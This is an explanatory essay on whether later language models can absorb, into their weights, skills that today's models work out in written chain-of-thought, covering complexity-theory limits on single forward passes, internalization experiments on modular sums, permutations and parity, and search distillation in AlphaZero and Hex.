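# Whether AI models absorb skills that once needed written reasoning

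## Written reasoning, learned knowledge and the argument that one becomes the other

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by predicting what is likely to come next from the words so far. Many of them answer hard questions more reliably when they first write out intermediate steps. Since late 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning model", AI companies have trained models to do this at length. The writing takes time and money, but it also leaves a record that people can read, so it matters whether later models will still need it. According to one popular argument, they will not, because they will have learned in training to answer directly whatever today's models have to work out in writing.

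### Weights, tokens and forward passes

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns input into output. The largest models had more than a trillion of them by 2024, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). During training, the model predicts what follows a piece of text, and an algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Repeating this over an enormous body of text takes a great deal of computation, called training compute. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model.

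Text enters the network as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which pick out which earlier tokens matter to which later ones. The final layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces one new token, which the program adds to the text before running the network again.

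A small task shows what difference written steps make. Add a list of numbers modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained small transformers on this task among others. If $q_t$ is the running total after $t$ numbers and $\sigma_{t+1}$ is the next number on the list, the rule is

$$q_{t+1} = (q_t + \sigma_{t+1}) \bmod 7.$$

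Suppose a model has to add the numbers 3, 5, 6, 2, 4 and give the remainder after dividing by 7. If it writes each running total as a remainder, it produces 3, 1, 0, 2, 6, and the last of these is the answer. No step is harder than 6 + 6. These totals are a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can then read back. A model that replies "6" at once gives a one-pass answer, because it has to compute the remainder from the five numbers in a single forward pass.

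A model that answers in one forward pass can do a vast number of operations side by side but only a limited number one after another, because engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network and each layer has to wait for the one below it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) says this bounded depth limits what transformers can express, and that chain of thought adds sequential steps beyond it. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast scenario published in April 2025, explains that results from the upper layers can get back to the lower layers only through a token. Once the model has written the 0 that follows the third number, that 0 enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and the whole stack of layers is free for the next addition. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likens each written token to a recurrent state,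 a memory that a machine updates at every step and carries forward.

Written reasoning can hold only a little information per token. *AI 2027* calculates that one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries 16.6 bits. The lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers hold thousands of values. This limit does not matter for sums modulo 7, because a running total has only seven possible values, but a model may lose much of a half-formed idea about a proof when it writes the idea down.

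Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a particular query, as opposed to the computation used to set its weights. The most direct way to use more of it is to write a longer chain of thought. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists two other ways: producing several complete answers and choosing among them, and searching through a structured set of intermediate states. A model's reasoning budget is the number of tokens, samples or search steps it may use on a query.

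Written steps do not always contribute to a model's answer, even when they appear to. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanics of reasoning, describes them as an external memory that the model updates as it goes. But it also describes models that work toward the answer directly from the question while following the written procedure, and models that write a justification after reaching an answer. If a model would have reached 6 without writing running totals, a successor that omits them has not absorbed a skill that once needed written reasoning.

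### The argument in premises

With the sum as the test case, the argument runs as follows.

1. Written reasoning produces correct answers that the model would not give in one pass. (With running totals, it adds long lists correctly.)
2. Those answers can become training data. (Someone stores each list together with its correct remainder.)
3. Training on that data makes the answer available directly. (The new weights turn a list into its remainder with nothing written in between.)
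4. So a task that needs written reasoning now will not need it later.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers using heavy reasoning within the training process and describes one extreme form as "recursive self-improvement via iterated distillation and amplification". The scenario *AI 2027* explains the cycle. Amplification means taking a model, M0, and spending much more computation on each answer, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best results. Distillation means training a new model, M1, to reach the same results faster and with less computation. The cycle then starts again from M1. Board game programs have long worked this way, training a network to imitate the results of its own slow search. In the scenario's version of 2027, a fictional company keeps compressing the conclusions of long deliberation "into single steps".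 Because the scenario is a forecast, it doesn't provide evidence that the cycle works for language.

The obvious way to test whether reasoning produces better answers is to give one model the same questions with and without written steps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* credits early work on chain-of-thought prompting with substantial gains in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. But in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked a model trained on chemistry problems to think more before answering, and no such instruction raised accuracy at any stage of training. At one stage, its reasoning grew to 651 tokens on average, against 488 when they simply sampled another answer. The model had never been trained to use the extra length, and it had learned from its training data to go through a problem once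 without reconsidering. This result does little to weaken the claim for models whose training rewards useful reasoning, but it does mean that length is a poor measure of how much reasoning a model has done.

Turning answers into training data requires two steps that the argument tends to leave out. First, someone has to run the training. Search, repeated sampling and longer reasoning can improve the answer to one query, but as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out, they usually leave the system unchanged afterward. Adding a thousand lists correctly does not in itself make a model better at adding the next one. Second, someone has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A few lines of code can do that for sums modulo 7. *AI 2027* acknowledges that early versions of the cycle worked on mathematics and coding, where clear answers exist, and has to assume that later models become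 good enough at judging work that is harder to check. How far the argument extends beyond mathematics and code therefore depends partly on how well models can judge such work.

Testing the premise that training makes the answer directly available requires training experiments. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares training on a stronger model's full reasoning, training on its final answer alone, and training on mixtures of the two. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) starts with full written steps and gradually removes them from the training data. In the running example, the model would first learn to write 3, 1, 0, 2, 6, then 1, 0, 2, 6, and so on until only the 6 remained.

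The argument is weakest in its use of "the answer", which can mean the answer to this list or the answer to any list of this kind. Few would dispute that training can store the first sort of answer. But the conclusion needs the second sort, because the issue is whether a later model will still have to reason through questions whose answers it hasn't already seen. To test the conclusion, researchers would have to give successive models new questions of the same difficulty and allow no written steps.

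People in this debate mix up three claims and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. The weakest is that extra reasoning can raise a model's score as much as extra training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that on certain science and mathematics benchmarks, a model of similar scale would need about ten times the training compute to match the score without reasoning. That doesn't show whether skills that rely on written reasoning ever move into the model's weights. The claim that a particular skill has moved there is stronger, and needs evidence about that skill. The strongest claim is that models in general need less written reasoning. This could be false even if models absorbed every skill on today's tests, since people would probably move on to harder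 problems, and a model that can add 25 numbers without writing anything down may still need written reasoning to add 500.

### What counts as internalization

Tsilivis and colleagues have given the idea a precise form. They use the word internalization for a change of weights after which a network carries out in far fewer steps a procedure that once took it many. Write $\theta$ for the old weights and $h_\theta(x)$ for what the network computes from input $x$ in one run. Let $P(h_\theta)$ stand for a slower procedure that uses this network, perhaps many times over, such as writing out a chain of thought and reading off the last token. New weights $\theta'$, different from $\theta$, internalize the procedure if two conditions hold for every possible input $x$:

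$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Time}_{h_{\theta'}}(x) < \mathrm{Time}_{P(h_\theta)}(x).$$

The new network gives the same answer as the old procedure on every input, but faster. If one forward pass on a text of length $n$ takes time $r(n)$, then writing a chain of thought of $T$ tokens takes at least $r(n) + r(n+1) + \dots + r(n+T-1)$, because each token lengthens the text. The new network answers in one pass, which takes $r(n)$. For the five-number list, it needs one pass instead of five.

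The definition covers outputs and running times, but not method. A network that adds all five numbers at once and then takes the remainder of 20 satisfies it as well as one that goes through 3, 1, 0, 2, 6 inside its layers. The definition also requires the same outputs on all inputs, including those the old procedure got wrong. If that procedure made mistakes on one list in a hundred, a faithful internalization would make mistakes on the same lists. A company that keeps only correct answers as training data has a slightly different goal, which suits its purposes better.

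Both networks must also belong to the same class, meaning they have roughly the same design but different weights. Tsilivis and colleagues chose this requirement by analogy with a single brain that reorganises itself with practice, and to distinguish internalization from distillation, where one kind of model may learn from another. The popular argument is about successor models, which may well be larger or built differently. If next year's model has more layers and does the sum in one pass, the improvement could come from the extra layers or from training on the older model's reasoning, and comparing the two models cannot separate these effects.

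For practical use, Tsilivis and colleagues offer a looser standard than exact agreement on every input. It requires only that the fast network's average error, over a stated distribution of inputs, be within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the slow procedure's average error. Most of their experiments fit this standard. The two systems can meet it while making errors on quite different questions, and meeting it doesn't show how well the fast network handles inputs that the distribution rarely produces.

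### Results that look like absorption

Suppose an older model had to write out running totals to add modulo 7, and a newer model gives the right remainder without any apparent working. The newer model may have absorbed the addition, but four other explanations fit the same observation.

The model may have memorised the answers, since there are only 16,807 lists of five numbers from 0 to 6. In a July 2024 remark quoted by Simon Willison, the researcher Andrej Karpathy said that language models can recite the SHA hashes of common numbers (long strings that a standard formula derives from them) and can sometimes retain a lot of detail after a single update of their weights. On questions about facts, a model can appear to reason even if it has never seen the question. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, warn that names which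 often appear together in the training text can make a model look as though it had reasoned from one to the other. Memorisation is easier to rule out in arithmetic because the numbers vary so much. Tsilivis and colleagues rule it out in their experiments by using lists of 25 numbers, which have more than $10^{21}$ possibilities, far too many for any training set to cover. A complete table of the 16,807 short lists would still meet their strict definition, because it agrees on every input and is fast. Test results are misleading when the model has memorised the answers to the test questions and few others.

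The model may have learned to write less. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instruct a reasoning model to be concise, then train the same model to behave that way without the instruction by matching its probabilities token by token to those of the concise version. The trained model still reasons in writing, but more briefly. If it drops pleasantries and second thoughts but still writes the running totals 3, 1, 0, 2, 6, it has absorbed none of the arithmetic. It has absorbed part of the arithmetic if it now writes only 1, 2, 6, doing two additions at a time and adding the leftover number at the end. Token counts alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Sang and colleagues consider much of what reasoning models write to be noise, which suggests that a model can cut plenty of text before it has to cut any arithmetic.

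A third possibility is that the model still writes out the steps, but in its visible answer. Several recent models are hybrids that use one set of weights in two modes. In "thinking" mode, the model writes a separate block of reasoning before its reply. In "non-thinking" mode, the software supplies an empty block and the model goes straight to its reply, which can be any length. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open hybrid model, on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. In thinking mode it solved 63 percent, using an average of 11,394 tokens. In non-thinking mode it solved 24 percent. It still wrote 4,062 tokens on average, with phrases such as "wait" in the middle of what should have been a summary, so the 24 percent does not measure performance without written reasoning.

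Training can widen this gap between label and behaviour. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode with rewards for correct final answers. On 90 competition problems, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its replies also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 per reply to 13. The researchers then scaled up the change that training had made to the weights. At three times the original change, 51 percent of replies contained the marker that closes a block of thinking, although no block was open. The original model had not produced that marker in any of 1,260 replies. With scaling, accuracy peaked at 0.72, just below the 0.74 that the original model reached in thinking mode. Training seems to have restored written reasoning that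 non-thinking mode had suppressed, rather than moved that reasoning into the weights.

In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) tried to measure how much of such gains comes from this source. They found the direction in which a network's internal activity differs between thinking and non-thinking modes, and pushed untrained models along it during non-thinking replies. This recovered 92 to 110 percent of the accuracy gain from the best training run without changing the weights, so the gain is poor evidence that training put something new into them. They also took nine trained versions that had improved and pushed their activity back by the amount it had drifted, which removed 42 to 79 percent of the improvement. Pushing in a random direction left accuracy almost unchanged, so simple damage is unlikely to explain the loss. The models had at most about eight billion parameters and were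 tested on competition mathematics, and the share could differ elsewhere. The part of the gain that survived is not necessarily absorption either, since the models were still free to write out their working.

Some checks for leaked reasoning can miss it. The rubric in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for hybrid models that handle images as well as text, counts hesitant self-talk as leakage but exempts a polished explanation laid out as "Step 1" and "Step 2". That exemption makes sense if the aim is a tidy reply, but not if the aim is to test whether a model has absorbed a skill, because a neat list of running totals gives the model the same extra forward passes as a rambling one. Allowing no tokens before the answer is a safer test.

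Finally, the model may have found a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs. For example, if lists of 25 numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 6, their plain totals cluster around 75, and more than 99 percent fall between 45 and 105. A network could learn to add all the numbers in parallel and then convert totals in that range to remainders after division by 7. It would pass any test made of similar lists, but a list of twenty-five sixes totals 150, and the network would not have learned that the remainder is 3. A model that writes its running totals as remainders avoids this problem because it never has to add more than 6 + 6.

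This network is imagined, but Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern in real ones. Their networks tended to get worse on lists with unusual totals as the written steps disappeared, and they conclude that these networks did not internalize the procedure in the strict sense. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), transformers learned to draw conclusions from stored facts without writing out steps, but only after training continued far past the point where they fitted their training data. On out-of-distribution tests, whose inputs are drawn differently from the training inputs, they could compare facts but failed to chain them together. So the weakness depends on the kind of reasoning. Whether a skill counts as absorbed also depends on the definition. A network that handles only ordinary lists fails the strict definition but can meet the looser one, which uses average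 performance on ordinary lists, so someone who needs only those lists could reasonably call the skill absorbed.

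## What one forward pass can compute, and what training can find

A network can absorb a step-by-step procedure only if some setting of its weights carries out the whole procedure in one forward pass. Training must also find that setting, and it may fail. Most of what researchers know about whether such a setting exists comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they need. They know less about whether training will find it, and the firmest proofs concern very simple networks learning artificial tasks.

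### How depth limits a single pass

A model's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent operations it can perform in one forward pass. A longer input gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but doesn't raise that limit.

To turn this into theorems, researchers compare the network with a Boolean circuit, a web of logic gates that each take in some bits and put out one. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. The relevant class of problems, $\mathsf{TC}^0$, contains each problem that circuits of some constant depth can solve at every input length $n$, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of $n$. The gates may take in any number of bits at once, and some of them can check whether at least a certain number of those bits are 1. This ability to count lets shallow circuits add up a long column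 of numbers, multiply and divide.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can reproduce a single forward pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers. One pass therefore cannot solve a problem outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, whatever the weights. The proof assumes that the number of bits used to store each number inside the network grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, and that the network's components need similarly little memory. This is fairly generous, because real networks typically use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the input is.

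That theorem does not depend on an unproven conjecture, but proofs that a particular problem lies outside the class usually do. For example, if shallow circuits could solve systems of linear equations of every size, they could also solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called $\mathsf{P}$. Few complexity theorists believe they can, but nobody has ruled it out. Merrill and Sabharwal add that their negative results apply only to inputs that are "large enough" and, for the most part, to exact solutions. A transformer might well solve small systems of equations in one pass.

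The limit is tighter when the network computes with less precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that use a constant number of bits and round after every addition, as real hardware does. One pass of such a network fits into $\mathsf{AC}^0$, a smaller class whose circuits have no counting gates. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that these circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. In this model, a single pass would also fail at sums modulo 7 once the lists were long enough, because rounding would make the count inaccurate. The lists of 25 numbers in the previous section are far too short for that, since their totals never exceed 150.

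### How much power written steps add

Written tokens get around this limit, and *how many* of them the model may write turns out to matter a great deal. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* uses $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$, and proves that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

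The left side contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. For each one, some transformer can solve it by writing about $t(n)$ tokens. The right side contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. A transformer that writes about $t(n)$ tokens can't solve any problem outside this set.

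If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens), the gain is slight at best. The paper could not identify a concrete problem where so few steps would help. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. A machine that keeps a running total modulo 7, for example, has seven states. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$.

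The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer, in which each attention head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, no token attends to itself, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input separately. The upper limits hold with or without these assumptions. Concluding that a linear number of steps adds something new also requires assuming that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to $\log n$. This too is widely believed but unproven.

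Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer of constant depth and precision can imitate any circuit of $T$ gates if it writes $T$ steps. In their construction, the model writes one token per gate. The code that marks each position in the text also records the type of the next gate and where its inputs come from, so the model can fetch two earlier values, combine them and write down the result. They also explain why a few steps add so little. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form only 1,024 possible chains, and a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

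These existence results show what a model could do with written steps, but not whether any training run would produce that ability. The construction by Li and colleagues even allows different weights for each input length, whereas a company trains a single network for all lengths.

### Shortcuts through long procedures

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a procedure with 1,000 steps usually needs far fewer than 1,000 layers or 1,000 written tokens.

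Given five cups in a row and a list of instructions that each rearrange them, one can find the final order by carrying out the instructions one at a time or by merging them first. Two neighbouring instructions can be merged without knowing where any cup is, because "swap the first two" followed by "swap the last two" is itself a rearrangement. If a network merges all neighbouring pairs at once, 1,000 instructions become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one remains. The sum 3 + 5 + 6 + 2 + 4 modulo 7 works the same way. The first round merges 3 and 5 into 1, and 6 and 2 into 1. The second merges those results into 2, and the third adds the leftover 4 to get 6.

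Liu and colleagues proved that this trick works for every finite-state machine. A transformer can follow a machine with $|Q|$ states for $T$ steps using $O(\log T)$ layers, and the widest part of each layer grows only with $|Q|^2$. They call any solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$.

Many machines allow a better shortcut, in which the number of layers doesn't depend on $T$. A single layer can find the parity of a string of bits, because an attention head can average all the bits at once and the rest of the layer can use that average to tell whether the number of ones is odd or even. The same method works for counting modulo 7. Two layers can work out where someone ends up after a long list of steps left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end. More generally, by a theorem from algebra, many machines can be broken down into counters and simple memory units,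 stacked to a height that depends only on the number of states. However, the width in the general construction grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

This treatment doesn't work for the five cups. Mathematicians call a machine solvable if it breaks down into counters and memory units, and a machine that tracks rearrangements of five objects does not. In 1986, David Barrington proved that any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$ can be recoded as a long list of such rearrangements. If a network of fixed depth and reasonable width could track the cups through lists of any length in one pass, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ would be the same class. If the classes differ, the number of layers has to grow with the length $T$ of the list, although growth proportional to $\log T$ is enough.

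Tasks that look equally sequential on the page can differ in whether they can be done in parallel. When a model writes out the running totals for a sum modulo 7 or the running positions of five cups, both tasks seem to require working step by step. The sum can be computed in parallel, but computer scientists believe that tracking the cups is inherently serial, meaning that no amount of parallel work at a fixed depth can replace doing the steps in order. The length of a chain of thought is therefore a poor guide to whether a later model could do without it.

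### Testing serial tasks

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on both kinds of task. Besides addition modulo 7, they used three tasks that are hard to parallelise: composing rearrangements of five objects, squaring a number again and again modulo a prime, and finding the output of a given logic circuit. (Their version of the squaring task doesn't quite meet the conditions of the hardness assumption behind it.)

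To test whether written steps help only by giving the training algorithm more to learn from, the researchers also trained networks to predict every intermediate result without letting them read those results back. Shallow networks trained this way managed addition modulo 7 at moderate lengths. On the rearrangements of five objects, they mostly stayed at around 20 percent, no better than picking an object at random, while networks that could reread their steps solved the task. The extra information in training was evidently not enough, because the networks lacked a way to use their layers repeatedly.

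Theorems about exact solutions leave a loophole, because a network might fail on a few rare inputs and still get nearly everything right. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, try to close it by looking at average accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit $C$ of depth $d$ and size $n^s$ can reach on randomly drawn inputs $x$ with correct answers $y(x)$:

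$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\, \Pr_{x}\left[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\right].$$

When a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's contents, the model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. Filler tokens don't help, because they make the computation wider but not deeper.

For the test case, they used the 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Random guessing is right one time in 60, and they give this as the ceiling on accuracy for long inputs, citing a 2013 result by Miles and Viola. The ceiling must depend on an unproven assumption, because proving it outright would also show that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, which is still an open question.

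The experiments fit the prediction closely. Small transformers trained to write each running product were always right on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, against 1.7 percent for guessing. Other networks were trained to answer without a chain, with the correct running product as a target at every position. They could follow about 8 rearrangements with 2 layers, 30 with 4 layers and 110 with 8. That is well over one rearrangement per layer, as one would expect if training finds shortcuts, but each network still had a limit on how long a list it could follow.

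Some failures in these experiments have a cause other than a lack of depth. He and colleagues also posed the rearrangement task in plain language to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62 percent right on lists of four rotations. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3 percent at any length. Four steps are far too few for a theorem about long inputs to apply, and the models did equally badly on two other tasks of the same form that shallow circuits can solve. They probably failed because nothing in their training had prepared them to do such tasks in one pass.

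Their small networks provide a cleaner example. One of the parallelisable tasks has 60 possible answers, and simple counting narrows these down to four. A shallow circuit can compute the right one every time. On lists of 128, the networks trained without a chain were right only a quarter of the time, the score expected from counting and then guessing among those four. The weights they needed may well exist, but training did not find them.

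### Parity, and why training can miss an easy answer

Computer scientists often study this gap with a puzzle. The input is a string of $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. The correct answer is the product of the bits at $k$ secret positions that stay the same for every string. The product is $+1$ if an even number of those bits are $-1$. The network has to learn the rule from many strings paired with their answers.

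Suppose there are 8 hidden bits and in one string they are

$$-1,\ +1,\ -1,\ -1,\ +1,\ +1,\ -1,\ +1.$$

A model that multiplies eight numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, one after another writes seven products, $-1, +1, -1, -1, -1, +1, +1$, and the last is the answer. It could instead multiply them in pairs. The four pairs give $-1, +1, +1, -1$, those give $-1, -1$, and the final product is $+1$. This also takes seven multiplications, but they fall into three levels, and all the multiplications within a level can happen at once. Three layers are therefore enough to multiply in pairs, and a single layer can find the answer by counting the $-1$s. The network can easily represent the answer once it has the right positions.

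Finding the positions is the hard part. If the input has 30 bits, there are 5,852,925 ways to choose 8 of them. Now suppose a network has found seven of the right positions and ignores the eighth. Its product differs from the correct answer whenever the missing bit is $-1$, which happens half the time, so it does no better than a coin toss. Gradient training works by making small changes that reduce the error, and here being almost right reduces the error no more than being completely wrong. (The puzzle isn't hard for every method. A program that treated the examples as a system of linear equations could recover the hidden positions quickly.)

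*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki that makes this precise. The theorem covers hidden sets whose size grows in proportion to $n$, and training procedures that have access only to slightly inaccurate gradients. If the numbers of examples and gradient queries are both polynomial in $n$, the trained model's mean squared error almost certainly stays close to 1, which is the error of a model that always answers 0.

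Written steps break the search into small pieces. To learn where the first product in the tree comes from, the network only has to find the right pair among the 435 possible pairs of 30 positions. The correct pair stands out in the gradient even when the network has learned none of the others.

### Removing the steps in stages

The question for absorption is whether a network can keep what it learned from the written steps after they are gone. Huang and colleagues prove that it can, at least for a simplified transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers. With 8 hidden bits, training has three stages:

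1. All seven products are in the training text, and the first layer learns which pairs of input bits produce the four products at the bottom of the tree.
2. Zeros replace those four products. The second layer learns to compute the next two from what the first layer now holds internally.
3. Zeros replace those two as well, and the third layer learns to produce the answer.

The original method, by Deng, Choi and Shieber, removes written steps a few at a time. Removing one product per stage would take $k-1$ stages, or seven here, whereas removing a whole level per stage takes $\log_2 k$, or three. According to the theorem, if $n$ is large enough and each stage uses somewhat more than $n^2$ fresh examples, one gradient update per stage is enough. With probability approaching 1, the final network then gives the correct product in a single forward pass, with an error that shrinks faster than any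 power of $n$. The network has then learned a rule that direct training could not find with polynomial resources.

The proof depends heavily on hand-designed features of the model and algorithm. Training changes only the attention weights, and attention depends only on a token's position. A custom mask limits each product to inputs from lower levels of the tree, and preset gates assign one level to each layer. Multiplication is built in through a fixed link function $\phi$ with $\phi(0) = -1$ and $\phi(\pm 1) = 1$, so if attention averages two bits $a$ and $b$, then $\phi\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) = ab$. After every update, the algorithm rounds the attention weights to whole numbers, which stops later stages from disturbing layers that are already trained. The blank positions stay in the input as scratch space, so the final network has more room to compute than a model that receives only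 the question.

The network still has to learn where to look. Direct training cannot find this, so the theorem does address the central difficulty, but it doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would discover the tree or the multiplication on its own. A language model's reasoning also doesn't usually divide into neat levels, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using their method on language models would require some rule for deciding what to remove at each stage.

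They tested the theorem on 30 input bits with 16 hidden ones, using a four-layer network with the same simplifications. The error jumped each time a level of written products was removed, then fell back to nearly zero, and the final network got all 2,000 test strings right. In its attention maps, each layer concentrated on the two values it had to multiply. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified one-layer network, from which they remove the written steps one at a time.

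### Which skills a later model could absorb

These results support part of the argument that later models will directly answer questions that today's models have to work out in writing. A network of fixed depth can handle a task that parallelises, such as summing modulo 7, at any length the network's numerical precision allows. A deep or wide enough network can do a serial task in one pass if the task has a maximum length. In both cases, the existing written steps may make the skill learnable, as they do for parity.

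For serial tasks of unlimited length, the theory suggests the opposite. He and colleagues apply their bound to models that have learned to leave out their written steps, since these also answer in one pass. The same limit holds for models that replace text with a constant number of hidden reasoning steps. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, no training data can teach a fixed-depth network to follow the five cups through arbitrarily long lists in one pass. A later model with more layers would handle longer lists before it failed. So the argument may hold for a test with 30 rearrangements but not for the general skill.

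Some tasks may never need written reasoning. He and colleagues mention Jev, a commercial model announced in September 2026 that answers in a single pass and is meant for tasks such as classifying texts, routing requests and extracting information. They expect one pass to be enough for such tasks. Nobody knows how much competition mathematics a model can do in one pass. The problems are short, but their solutions may contain long chains of dependent steps, and a model that fails them without written reasoning may have too few layers or may not have had the right training.

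## Trading training against thinking in games and language models

Board games offer the clearest measurements of how far training can replace thinking. A program can choose a move from a single forward pass or first look ahead through possible continuations, and researchers can count how many positions it examines. Some programs also train on the results of their own search, which directly tests whether thinking can end up in the weights. For language models, researchers have mostly measured how much test-time compute is needed to match the score from a given amount of training compute.

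### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero is a program from the company DeepMind that learns chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it no knowledge of these games beyond their rules. For each position $s$, its neural network produces

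$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ contains a probability for every move and $v$ predicts the result, from $-1$ for a loss to $+1$ for a win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores what might happen next. It follows one line of play after another, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that it hasn't tried often. At the end, the share of visits that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

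These second probabilities are usually better than the network's first guess. Training therefore pulls the guess toward them. Once the game has ended with result $z$, the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one. The second is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the third discourages large weights. If the network gave a knight move a probability of 20 percent and the search spent 60 percent of its visits on it, training pushes that probability toward 60 percent.

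The next search then starts from better guesses. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that search makes each new game slightly better than those already in the training queue, and that new games gradually replace old ones. AlphaZero's training is a working example of the amplification and distillation cycle that language models go through in the *AI 2027* scenario.

AlphaZero still searched after it was trained. In matches with a minute per move, it examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, or nearly five million per move. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, examined 70 million per second and won none of their 100 games. AlphaZero's network had evidently replaced a lot of search. But AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so a well-trained network does not necessarily make further thinking less useful.

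Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, measured both halves of such a cycle in Hex, a game in which two players place stones to connect opposite sides of a rhombic board. They started with an ordinary tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games before every move. Over several rounds, they trained a network to imitate the search's choices in 400,000 positions on a 9×9 board. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated.

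Anthony and his co-authors then used the network to guide the search, and this combination beat the original search in 97 percent of games. The network roughly halved the search's speed, but this matters little, because doubling the number of simulations in the original search raised its win rate only to 56 percent. Although the network had absorbed enough to do without 10,000 simulations, search still made it much stronger. Networks don't always learn this much from search, however. In earlier work by other researchers on Atari games, a network fell well short of the search it imitated, even with 800,000 example moves.

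### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex to measure the trade-off between training and search. Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The agents' networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. Jones also saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents to compare them at different stages of training.

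To compare their strength, Jones used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. On this scale, a player with a lead of $\Delta$ points can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 percent.

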